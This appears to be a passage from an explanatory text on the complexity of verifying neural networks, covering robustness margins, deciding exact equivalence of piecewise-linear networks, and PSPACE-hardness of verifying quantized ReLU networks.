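In robustness problems, a smallest margin of exactly zero would usually be a coincidence. When verifiers leave images undecided in experiments, loose bounds and time limits are therefore more likely causes than the open question about exponentials.

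Two networks compute the same function only if the difference between their outputs is zero for every input, as it should be after converting a tanh network into a sigmoid network. A tolerant verifier can prove that the difference is tiny but not that it is zero. Wurm shows that exact equivalence is in coNP for piecewise-linear networks, so an algorithm can always decide it.

All these results assume exact real arithmetic, but deployed networks use finite-precision numbers. Verifying a network with finitely many possible inputs is decidable whatever its activation, since a verifier could in principle try them all. Verification can still be hard, however. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verifying quantized ReLU networks, which use low-precision numbers, is PSPACE-hard when the property refers to individual bits. The problem is then at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial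 amount of memory, a class that contains all of NP.
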